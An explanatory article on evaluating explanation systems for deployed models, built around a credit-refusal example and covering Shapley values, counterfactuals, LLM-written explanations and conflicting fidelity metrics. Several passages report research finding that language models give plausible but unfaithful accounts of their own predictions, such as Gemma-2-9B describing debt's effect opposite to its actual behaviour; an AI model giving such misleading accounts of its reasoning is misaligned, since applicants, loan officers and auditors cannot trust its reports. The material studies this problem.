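# Evaluating explanation systems for deployed models: fidelity, latency, user effort and legal compliance

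## What an explanation system does and what is measured

An explanation system is the part of a deployed AI product that gives people reasons for a model's outputs. Its software is called the explanation layer. Explanation systems exist because many models in commercial use, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model. Evaluators judge an explanation system by whether its reasons accurately describe the model, how much running time it adds, how much effort it takes to use, and whether it meets any legal duty to explain.

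Consumer credit raises questions of fidelity, latency, user effort and legal compliance. For example, a lender might refuse any applicant whose chance of default, as estimated by a model, exceeds 20%. An applicant who earns £30,000 and spends 40% of it on debt payments is refused because the model estimates a 40% chance of default. The applicant wants to know why they were refused and what might change the decision. A loan officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. Some months later, an auditor wants to know whether the model treats applicants properly in general.

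Loan officers, applicants, data scientists and auditors need different explanations. In a lending example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, the loan officer checks a recommendation against earlier applicants who resemble the current one, while the applicant wants reasons drawn from their own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) adds a data scientist who wants to see how the model behaves overall. An auditor's needs are closer to the data scientist's. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly argue that explanations of the whole system help an auditor most, though an explanation of a single case can show that something is wrong.

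### The forms an explanation takes

**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Many attribution tools use the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the calculation needs a reference input, a set of values to substitute for the applicant's own. For example, a reference applicant might have an income of £45,000, debt payments of 20% and a model estimate of 10%. The attribution must then explain the 30-percentage-point gap between this estimate and the actual applicant's. The model estimates 25% for the applicant's low income with the reference debt, and 15% for the reference income with the applicant's high debt. The applicant's values can replace the reference values in either order.

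| Order | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 10% to 25%: 15 points | 25% to 40%: 15 points |
| Debt first, then income | 15% to 40%: 25 points | 10% to 15%: 5 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 points | 10 points |

The two averages add up to the full 30 points. The order matters because the features interact. Separately, they would raise the estimate by 15 and 5 points. Their interaction adds another 10, which the averaging splits evenly between them.

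For *d* features, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the Shapley value of feature *i* as

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all d! orders, P is the set of features that come before *i* in an order, and v(P) is the model's output when only the features in P have the applicant's values. An exact answer requires 2^d evaluations of v. Two features need four. A credit model with 24 features needs almost 17 million, so practical tools estimate the value from a sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. The best-known family of such tools is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who proved that only one solution in a broad class of attribution methods has a certain set of desirable properties.

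Shapley values are unique only for a given definition of an absent feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that different definitions can give different values for the same prediction. Suppose the lender swaps the reference applicant for one who also earns £30,000 but has debt payments of 20%. The reference estimate becomes 25%, income gets zero, and debt gets all 15 points of the new gap. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people, so a reader who doesn't know the reference can't tell which comparison the numbers describe.

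LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the other widely used attribution method. It fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one around a single input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that if the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores. For the refused applicant, the software would generate many near-copies of the application, some with slightly higher income or slightly lower debt, record the credit model's estimate for each, and fit a linear formula to the results. If the formula's estimate rises by one point for every £1,000 of lost income, that slope is the score for income. LIME therefore describes how the model behaves for applications similar to this one, and someone has to decide how similar they should be.

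**A rationale** lists a few selected inputs, such as "income and debt payments" out of perhaps two dozen features. For a model that reads text, it might be a few highlighted words in a letter from the applicant's bank. A rationale is short, but it leaves out how much each input counted and often whether it counted for or against the applicant.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Everything else stays constant, and the change is ideally as small as possible, though they thought several different counterfactuals were often more useful than the single closest one. They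 wanted these explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and get a different result next time. None of these aims requires the lender to disclose the model's internal workings.

In the running example, an income of £45,000 lowers the estimate to 15% and changes the refusal to an offer. Cutting debt payments to 20% leaves the estimate at 25%, and the application is still refused. Yet the attribution with the second reference applicant attributed the whole difference to debt. An applicant who read that attribution as advice could pay off half the debt, apply again and be refused again.

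**Text written by a language model** is the newest form of explanation. The model can either put an existing attribution into sentences or supply the reasons itself. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested both uses on loans from the US platform LendingClub, with 24 features and three commercial language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash). When the prompt contained a ranking of features taken from the credit model, the language models reproduced it perfectly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed a count of delinquencies over the past two years to a count over two months.

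The result was very different when the prompt left out the ranking and held only the application, the loan's outcome and the credit model's estimate. The prompt asked for the four most important features. For a tree-based credit model, the answers shared on average between 10% and 23% of their features with SHAP's top four, while picking features at random would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 20% and 38%. The main obstacle is probably missing information, because one application and one probability do not determine what the credit model computed. The stronger language models that have appeared since would still be guessing unless they could run the credit model on altered applications.

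### What each measure observes

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents the behaviour of the model it explains. Many papers call this "faithfulness", but Stumpf and colleagues prefer "fidelity" because "faithfulness" suggests belief or trust. To measure fidelity, an evaluator observes the model's responses. For example, if an explanation attributes the refusal to income, the evaluator can change the income and record how much the estimate changes.

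Latency is the delay, in clock time, that the explanation layer adds. Much of it comes from running the model repeatedly. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict loan repayment from 21 features, and a single SHAP explanation took about 440 calls to the language model, even with sampling. Such a delay matters a good deal when a loan officer has the applicant on the telephone, but hardly at all for a letter that goes out next week.

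User effort is the time and strain of using an explanation, such as the minutes a loan officer spends reading the reasons and checking them against the file, and the mental load of doing so. Technical evaluations tend to leave it out. Stumpf and colleagues list cognitive load among the criteria that were missing or poorly defined in the published taxonomy their seminar started from.

Legal compliance is pass or fail. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice is due within 30 days and must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes model letters. One form in CFPB's *Appendix C to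 Part 1002* has a section for the principal reasons for the refusal, which the lender must complete in every case. Another, CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), is for lenders that use a credit-scoring system. It has a space for the reasons and a statement that the application did not score enough points.

Someone checking such a letter can see whether it was sent on time and whether the space for reasons is filled in. They need a fidelity test to find out whether those reasons played any part in the model's estimate.

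### Fidelity and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard account of the distinction between plausibility and fidelity, and complained that many researchers measured one and reported the other. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the loan experiments by AlMarri and colleagues include an example of each case.

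Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model from 2024, was asked how the ratio of debt to income affects repayment. It answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely, as bankers would expect. But when the same model predicted repayment, its SHAP values indicated that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. A refusal letter from this model that gave heavy debt as the reason would persuade both the applicant and the loan officer but, if the SHAP values are right, would misdescribe the model.

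The reverse case comes from LightGBM, the conventional tree-based model in the same study and the most accurate predictor tested. Its SHAP values showed that higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment. Lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, so a loan officer who read that a low interest rate had counted against an applicant would suspect a bug, even though the explanation accurately described the model.

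In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open language models whether each of 12 loan features had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with the models' SHAP values. Between 3 and 8 of the 12 answers agreed, depending on the model and the prompt, where guessing would give 4. This is limited evidence about systems in use now, because the models are old and small and the questions were about each feature in general rather than its effect for a particular applicant.

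Explanations can be plausible without being faithful, partly because systems often learn their style of explanation from people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* suggests that if a lender has kept the reasons its officers wrote for past decisions, a system can learn to give new reasons in the same form and language, which would feel familiar to the loan officer. Jacovi and Goldberg use this general kind of design, a text generator trained on human explanations, as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of fidelity. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that language models also favor plausibility over fidelity, because training on human preferences may work against truthful accounts of their own predictions.

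An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, distrust those with odd ones and make better decisions, although the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its output. By the same argument, better decisions by loan officers are a good reason to keep an explanation system, but they aren't evidence of its fidelity.

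### Why an explanation has no answer key

To mark an explanation right or wrong, an evaluator would need to know the model's true reasons, which the explanation was supposed to supply. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge fidelity by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking experts to write the correct reasons in advance does not help. A panel of loan officers would list what a sensible lender ought to consider, so if the model relied on something foolish, an explanation that accurately reported this would get a poor mark.

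Stumpf and colleagues note that in credit decisions, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender therefore cannot check the model's output, let alone the reasons for it, in the cases that call for an adverse action notice.

When an explanation looks strange, the fault may lie in the explanation method or in the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a person looking at the explanation cannot tell which. A loan officer who dismisses an odd result about interest rates as a software error may be ignoring an accurate report of a defect in the model.

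Every measure of fidelity is indirect. It tests something that should hold if the explanation is true, such as a change in the estimate when the named features change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Fidelity is even harder to measure when a language model explains its own outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that the same process produces the explanation and the prediction, with no separate access to how the prediction arose, and that asking for an explanation may itself affect the prediction. It argues that existing fidelity tests do not suit these explanations.

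Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict fidelity was unattainable because an explanation simplifies the model and so must leave something out. They proposed measuring how faithful explanations are on a given task or for a given group of inputs. A lender could find, for example, that explanations are faithful for salaried applicants but much less so for the self-employed, which is more useful than a single verdict on the method.

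### How many metrics exist

Researchers keep proposing new tests because they have no known correct explanations to compare against. A speaker at Stumpf and colleagues' seminar had counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. The most complete inventory of tests is the VXAI review (short for "evaluation of explainable AI") by Dembinsky and colleagues, who examined 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged more than 400 metrics into 41 groups.

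The review sorts the 41 groups of tests by purpose, by form of explanation, and by how much the test interferes with the system. It lists seven purposes: brevity, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, similar explanations for similar inputs, the same explanation on repeated runs, and efficiency. It lists five forms of explanation, including feature attributions, examples (among them counterfactuals) and natural language. The least invasive tests, in 13 groups, use only the explanation and the input, while the most invasive, in 2 groups, need specially prepared data or models. A lender could in principle apply 33 of the 41 groups to explanations from its live model, because they require at most running that model on altered inputs.

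Coverage is uneven, with 18 groups of metrics measuring fidelity directly, 12 measuring plausibility and only one, execution time, measuring efficiency. The review covers only automatic metrics, not user studies or legal requirements. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues found documented use of only two for natural-language explanations, though they believe others would transfer.

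A metric's popularity is a poor guide to its worth. The most popular group of metrics, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a supposedly known answer. The review warns that when human annotators supply that answer, the comparison tends to measure plausibility. Few metrics of any kind have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so the review recommends scoring a random explanation alongside the real one.

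## What fidelity scores compute and why they disagree

An evaluator computes a fidelity score by running the model on altered inputs and comparing the outputs with the explanation. Common formulas for this score can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. If a lender is comparing two lists of reasons for a refusal, the choice of formula may therefore determine which list scores better.

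The formulas below reuse v(P), the model's output when only the features in P have the applicant's values. N is the set of all features, and N∖R is every feature except those in R. For the refused loan applicant, v(N) is 40%. The output falls to 15% if the reference value replaces the applicant's income, or to 25% if it replaces the applicant's debt.

### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

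DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, proposed two scores for a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N∖R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. "Income" is a better rationale than "debt payments" on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is 25 points (40 minus 15) and its sufficiency loss is 15 points (40 minus 25), compared with 15 and 25 points for "debt payments".

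Some later papers define sufficiency so that a higher score is better, not a lower one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which explains a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases, uses a normalised version that reverses the calculation and sets negative differences to zero. Anyone comparing sufficiency scores from two papers first has to check whether higher or lower is better.

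Both scores also depend on the rationale's length, so fair comparisons need rationales of equal length. A rationale that names every feature has a sufficiency loss of zero, and deleting those features removes everything the model had to go on, so it does well on both scores without explaining anything. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues took its top k words as the rationale, with k set to the average length of human-marked rationales for that task. They also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids depending on a single cut-off.

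Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea to a whole ranking. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them for image classifiers, because they wanted a test that did not depend on people's views of which pixels mattered. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked features, then

deletion = average of v(N∖Sₖ) as k rises from zero to the full number of features

insertion = average of v(Sₖ) over the same steps.

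Each average is the area under a curve. A good ranking makes the score collapse early in deletion, which gives a small area, and recover early in insertion, which gives a large area.

The two curves also usually use different reference inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value, but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image because pasting pixels onto a plain background can create false evidence. For example, a classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

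*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that these details affect which explanation methods score best. Deletion starts from the original image and tests the model close to it, while insertion starts far from it. On 1,000 images, concentrated explanations did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion, on which its own method scored highest, and notes that the method from *RISE* does very well on insertion. A benchmark that reports only one of the curves therefore favours one style of explanation.

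### Testing the numbers in an attribution

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, tests whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the output. The evaluator fixes a number n, replaces many different sets S of n features, and calculates

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, v(N) − v(N∖S) ),

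where φᵢ is the attribution to feature i. The score rewards an attribution whose sums rise and fall in step with the actual drops in the model's score.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of change to the input. If f(x) is the model's score for input x, and I is a random vector of changes, then

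infidelity = E[ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

The sum is the change that the attribution predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual change. A lower infidelity score is better because it means the attribution predicts the amount of change more accurately.

The refused applicant's Shapley values were 20 points for income and 10 for debt. Replacing income alone lowers the estimate by 25 points, and replacing debt alone lowers it by 15. Each attribution is 5 points smaller than the fall it predicts, so infidelity is 25 squared points. Yet the faithfulness correlation is 1, because the larger attribution goes with the larger fall. With only two data points, the correlation is always 1 or −1 when it is defined. But the two scores can also disagree with more data points, because doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged and can greatly increase infidelity.

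That calculation counts each replacement as a change of size one. In general, the infidelity formula multiplies φᵢ by the size of the change, so φᵢ should be a rate, such as points per £1,000 of income. A Shapley value is already a total for the whole income gap, so multiplying it by the gap again gives a meaningless result. Yeh and colleagues warn that rates and totals measure different things and need separate comparisons.

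They also proved that the choice of perturbation, I, largely determines which attribution method scores best. If the perturbation makes tiny changes to single features, the best possible attribution approaches the model's gradient, its rate of change at that input. If it removes whole features one at a time, the best attribution is the drop in the model's output that each removal causes. If it removes groups of features with a certain set of weights, the best attribution is the Shapley value. An evaluator who picks I for convenience may therefore unknowingly decide which method scores best.

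### Adding noise

Instead of removing features, an evaluator can jog them slightly. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark whose datasets include three on consumer credit, used a pair of scores called PGI and PGU, for "prediction gap" on important and on unimportant features:

PGIₖ = E| f(x) − f(x with random noise added to the features in Sₖ) |

PGUₖ = E| f(x) − f(x with random noise added to all the other features) |

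PGI measures how much the prediction moves, in either direction, when noise is added to the features an attribution ranks highest, so higher is better. PGU measures the same for the remaining features, so lower is better. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that the literature uses two versions of PGI, one for a single set of top features and one that averages over many sets.

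PGI depends heavily on the width of the noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives the example of a model with two inputs that outputs 1 if the first is above zero and 0 otherwise, and ignores the second. When both inputs equal 2, a correct explanation ranks the first higher. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes the first input below zero only about once in 32,000 draws, so in practice PGI is zero for both the correct explanation and one that names the irrelevant input. With a standard deviation of 2, the prediction changes in about 16% of draws and the correct explanation scores higher. The paper's objection is that choosing a suitable width requires knowing in advance what a good explanation looks like.

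### Three choices behind every score

The formulas have a common structure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe each score by three choices: the altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for judging the model's response to each, and a way of aggregating the judgments. In symbols, the fidelity of an explanation e is

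A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω),

where ν is the distribution that supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ is the judging rule and A is the aggregation. The explanation must enter through ν or ℓ. For infidelity, ν supplies the random changes I, ℓ is minus the squared error between the predicted and actual change, and A is the mean. The minus sign makes high values good, as the framework requires.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) had already separated the way an evaluator alters the input from the way they judge the change in output. Shanklin and colleagues go further by rewriting eight published scores in their notation and checking that each rewritten score ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. They sort the scores into three groups:

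| Group | Score | Altered inputs | Result that counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Any chosen changes | Predicted change is close to actual change | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Sets of n features replaced | Larger attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | None, as there is one comparison |
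| Dependence | Deletion | Top features removed step by step | Score falls | Mean over steps |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise on top features | Score moves up or down | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Score stays high | None, as there is one comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top features restored step by step | Score rises | Mean over steps |
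| Retained support and invariance | PGU | Noise on all other features | Score stays still | Mean |

The paper's own table includes the area over the perturbation curve, a metric closely related to deletion, instead of deletion itself, which the paper covers in an appendix.

Correspondence scores test whether the attribution's numbers match changes in the model's score. Dependence scores test whether the model's score moves when the features it marks as important change. The last group tests whether those features are enough on their own to produce the output, or whether the unimportant ones can change without affecting it.

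Shanklin and colleagues then define what it means for two scores to conflict. Two scores are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations for which one score strictly favours one explanation and the other score strictly favours the other. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another, using a single model with four yes-or-no inputs and three attributions:

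| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score has a different winner. The model is not a freak, either: switching on an input never lowers its score.

A single conflicting case satisfies this definition, so the proof does not show how often the scores conflict on real models.

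### Two lists of reasons for one refusal

An example built on one by Shanklin and colleagues shows how a conflict could affect an applicant. The applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (using much of their available credit), a delinquency (a missed payment) and several recent inquiries from lenders. The model predicts the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. Compared with a reference applicant who has none of these problems, the delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilisation add 4 only when they occur together. The total increase is 9.5.

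The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, which gives 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that selects the factors with the largest Shapley values. Under this procedure, a letter with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries.

Suppose someone suggests delinquency and utilisation instead. To calculate comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes the named factors and measures how far the log-odds fall. They fall by 5.5 without delinquency and inquiries, and by 7 without delinquency and utilisation. The second fall is larger because the joint effect depends on high utilisation, so removing utilisation removes that effect too. Delinquency and utilisation therefore score higher on comprehensiveness.

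To measure sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the factors that the explanation names. Delinquency and inquiries add 5.5 out of 9.5, a loss of 4. Delinquency and utilisation add only 3, a loss of 6.5, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history. The explanation that names delinquency and inquiries therefore scores better on sufficiency.

The scores here use log-odds, whereas DeYoung and colleagues defined both on probabilities. Converting to probabilities changes the size of the gaps between the lists but not their order, because each score uses one altered application per list, and higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. If the reference applicant's log-odds are −5, a 0.7% chance of default, then comprehensiveness is 0.72 for delinquency and inquiries and 0.91 for delinquency and utilisation. The sufficiency losses are 0.37 and 0.87, respectively. Converting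 can change the order for scores that average or square several differences, so an evaluator must say which scale they used for those.

The conflict comes entirely from the interaction. If every factor added a fixed amount to the score, removing a list would lower the score by the list's total, and keeping only that list would lower it by the total of the other factors. Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency loss would then always add up to the full gap between the applicant and the reference, so a list that did better on one would do better on the other. They do add up to the full gap of 9.5 for delinquency and inquiries, but they add up to 13.5 for delinquency and utilisation because both scores count the joint effect of 4.

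Now change the model so that the penalty of 4 applies if either history is short or utilisation is high, and having both makes it no worse. The Shapley values are exactly the same as before, but the verdicts swap:

| When the penalty of 4 applies | Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors needed | Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Both factors needed | Delinquency, utilisation | 7 | 6.5 |
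| Either factor enough | Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Either factor enough | Delinquency, utilisation | 3 | 2.5 |

Comprehensiveness now favours delinquency and inquiries, because removing utilisation takes away none of the penalty while the short history remains. Sufficiency favours delinquency and utilisation, because high utilisation alone triggers the whole penalty. Neither score consistently favours factors that interact, and nobody could predict from the Shapley values which factors each score would favour.

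The conflict remains when the scores use a full curve. Suppose one ranking for the original model is delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation, and a second is utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history. The second does better on deletion because its curve has a lower average height over the five points, 3.5 against 4.0. The first does better on insertion because its curve has a higher average, 4.7 against 3.6.

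Even when infidelity is the only score used, which of two attributions does better can depend on how many factors the test removes at once. An alternative to the Shapley values is an attribution of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the amounts by which the log-odds fall when the evaluator removes each factor singly. If the test removes one factor at a time, these single-removal figures have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 2. If the test removes all four together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 9.5 and have an infidelity of 0, while the single-removal figures predict 13.5 and have an infidelity of 16.

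Shanklin and colleagues point out that correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries. If the lender's records overstated utilisation, a letter naming delinquency and inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check that figure. They do not conclude that lenders should always rank factors by single corrections, because that rule also fails when either factor alone is enough for the penalty. Correcting one of them then changes nothing, so the rule scores both factors at zero even though the penalty counts against the applicant.

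### Whether the disagreement is noise

Fidelity scores might conflict for at least three reasons. The scores might be noisy measurements of one underlying quantity, or people might disagree about what fidelity is. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a third reason, which is that people agree an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but this requirement is too incomplete to yield a score until someone fills in the details. They accept that all three can operate at once, but think the third best explains why the formulas differ.

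Some fidelity scores are noisy. A credit model with 24 features has about 2.7 million sets of 12, so anyone calculating faithfulness correlation for sets of that size will use a sample. Bhatt and colleagues did so and warned that their estimates might be inaccurate. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* found PGI unstable even with wide perturbation noise. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which popular fidelity scores correlated only weakly with one another, a result that noise in the scores alone could produce.

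*ERASER* reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same explanations on seven text datasets. On five of them, explanations based on the model's gradients scored better on comprehensiveness, while those based on its attention weights scored better on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps on those five datasets were only 0.009 to 0.015, so they could plausibly be due to chance. LIME beat both methods on both scores on six of the seven datasets, often by a wide margin. These results come from small 2019 models, but they suggest that the choice between the two scores may not matter when one explanation is much better than another.

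Noise cannot explain why the scores conflict in the four-factor example, because the model is known exactly and nothing is sampled. The same model produces an even starker conflict within a single score, the faithfulness correlation of the Shapley values. Computed over every possible set of a given size, so with no sampling error, it is −0.75 for sets of one factor, 0.45 for sets of two and 0.95 for sets of three. Depending on the set size, an evaluator could honestly report that the Shapley values are badly wrong or nearly perfect. Removing single factors always destroys the joint effect in full, which Shapley values understate, whereas removing three at a time shows what each factor does almost alone.

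If a disagreement between two scores disappears with more samples, it was sampling error, but if it remains when both scores are calculated exactly, the formulas are measuring different things. For tree-based models, which are common in lending, *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* offers a way to calculate PGI accurately, which would make that check easier. A better estimate does not determine how wide the noise added to the inputs should be.

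Replacing some features and not others can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as someone with a two-year credit history and a ten-year-old loan. The model may then react to the strangeness of the application rather than to the missing information. This is a measurement error if the evaluator meant to measure the effect of missing information, but not if they meant to learn how the model treats any input, realistic or not. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, including the reference input, can either introduce measurement error or change what is being measured.

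### Whether the concept itself is in dispute

Shanklin and colleagues give two arguments for the incomplete requirement. One is based on their rewritten formulas for the eight scores, which all evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They argue that the scores therefore share a standard of accuracy and differ only in the details, whereas a dispute over the concept would be about the standard itself. Their example is a dispute between someone who calls an explanation faithful when removing the named features lowers the model's score and someone who requires the model's internal computation to run through those features.

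This argument is weaker than it looks because of how the framework selects scores. Among other conditions, the judging rule may use only the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so the table could not have included a score that depends on the model's internals. The fact that all the scores in the table share a behavioural standard is therefore little evidence that researchers in general share it.

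Because of this restriction, every score in the framework gives an explanation the same mark for two credit models that produce identical outputs for every possible application, even if the models reach those outputs by different internal steps. Someone who thinks fidelity concerns input-output behaviour will accept this result, but someone who wants to know how the model reached its decision will find the scores inadequate. Changing the comparisons or the aggregation would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what fidelity means, which the framework leaves open.

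The other argument is more convincing, and it does not depend on the conditions. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features alone does not make one. "Delinquency and utilisation" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors or that they were enough to produce it. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since it might predict the effect of each change, rank the features, or only identify the top few.

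In the four-factor example, the conflict disappears once the letter states what it claims about the factors it lists. No other pair of corrections would lower the applicant's log-odds more than correcting delinquency and utilisation, which is the kind of claim comprehensiveness checks. Sufficiency checks how much a pair raises the log-odds by itself, and delinquency and inquiries raise them more than any other pair. Each list passes the test that fits its claim. Jacovi and Goldberg took a related view in a later paper, where they called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it with the chain of causes that people read into an explanation.

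When scores that only observe outputs still disagree after exact calculation, the best explanation is that the requirement is incomplete. This is a reason to write down the intended claim before choosing a score. A lender that tries several scores and reports the most favorable one learns nothing about the fidelity of its explanations.

### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers attributions and rationales for single predictions. Shanklin and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might extend to counterfactual explanations but do not attempt one. They chose their eight scores for variety, and many other fidelity metrics exist.

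They also exclude tests that alter the model. The best known is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model without them, and measures how much accuracy falls. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, because the retrained model has seen inputs with missing features, so they should not distort its predictions. Each measurement requires a full round of training. The result also describes the new model rather than the one that refused the applicant, and the new model may have learned to rely on other features.

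The framework sets out what someone has to justify, and requires them to justify it by how the explanation will be used, but it doesn't choose a score either. When Shanklin and colleagues apply it to refusal letters, they find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but competing considerations about how to treat joint effects. They leave the judging rule and the aggregation for future work.

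Before any of these scores can apply to an explanation that a language model writes in prose, someone has to extract a list or ranking of features from the text. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks language models to rank the features behind their answers, then tests the ranking against necessity and sufficiency separately. In a task where the model recommends advisers to clients, a feature's sufficiency score is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer after the evaluator masks the client's other 17 features. The list of candidate advisers stays visible, so a feature can count as sufficient only in combination with that list.

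## Testing the fidelity scores on models with known answers

When two fidelity scores disagree about a production model, nobody can tell which is right, because the true basis for the model's decisions is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose decision rule they know, generating explanations for it, and comparing them with that rule. For example, a lender could write a formula that refuses applicants based only on their debt payments, connect it to the explanation layer, and check that the explanations name debt payments and nothing else.

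Testers can get a known answer by writing the model by hand, so that they know exactly what it computes, or by planting a pattern in the training data. With a planted pattern, they know only which features carry information, and the trained model may rely on others. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that planted data may therefore give the wrong answer to test against, because finding the right one requires perfect knowledge of the model.

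### What XAI-Units plants, and which methods fail

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote a set of small neural networks by hand, each with one behaviour that an attribution method might explain wrongly. The simplest outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, some features cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A third has an interaction in which a category changes the weight of a number, so salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is older. In a fourth, zero is a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate. A fifth has irrelevant features that raise the score of every class equally and so never affect the prediction. Others compute logical AND and OR.

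The methods under test score features in different ways. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature. Integrated Gradients averages this rate along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations for those two inputs. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over random orders of the features, while KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model to the outputs for random sets of features.

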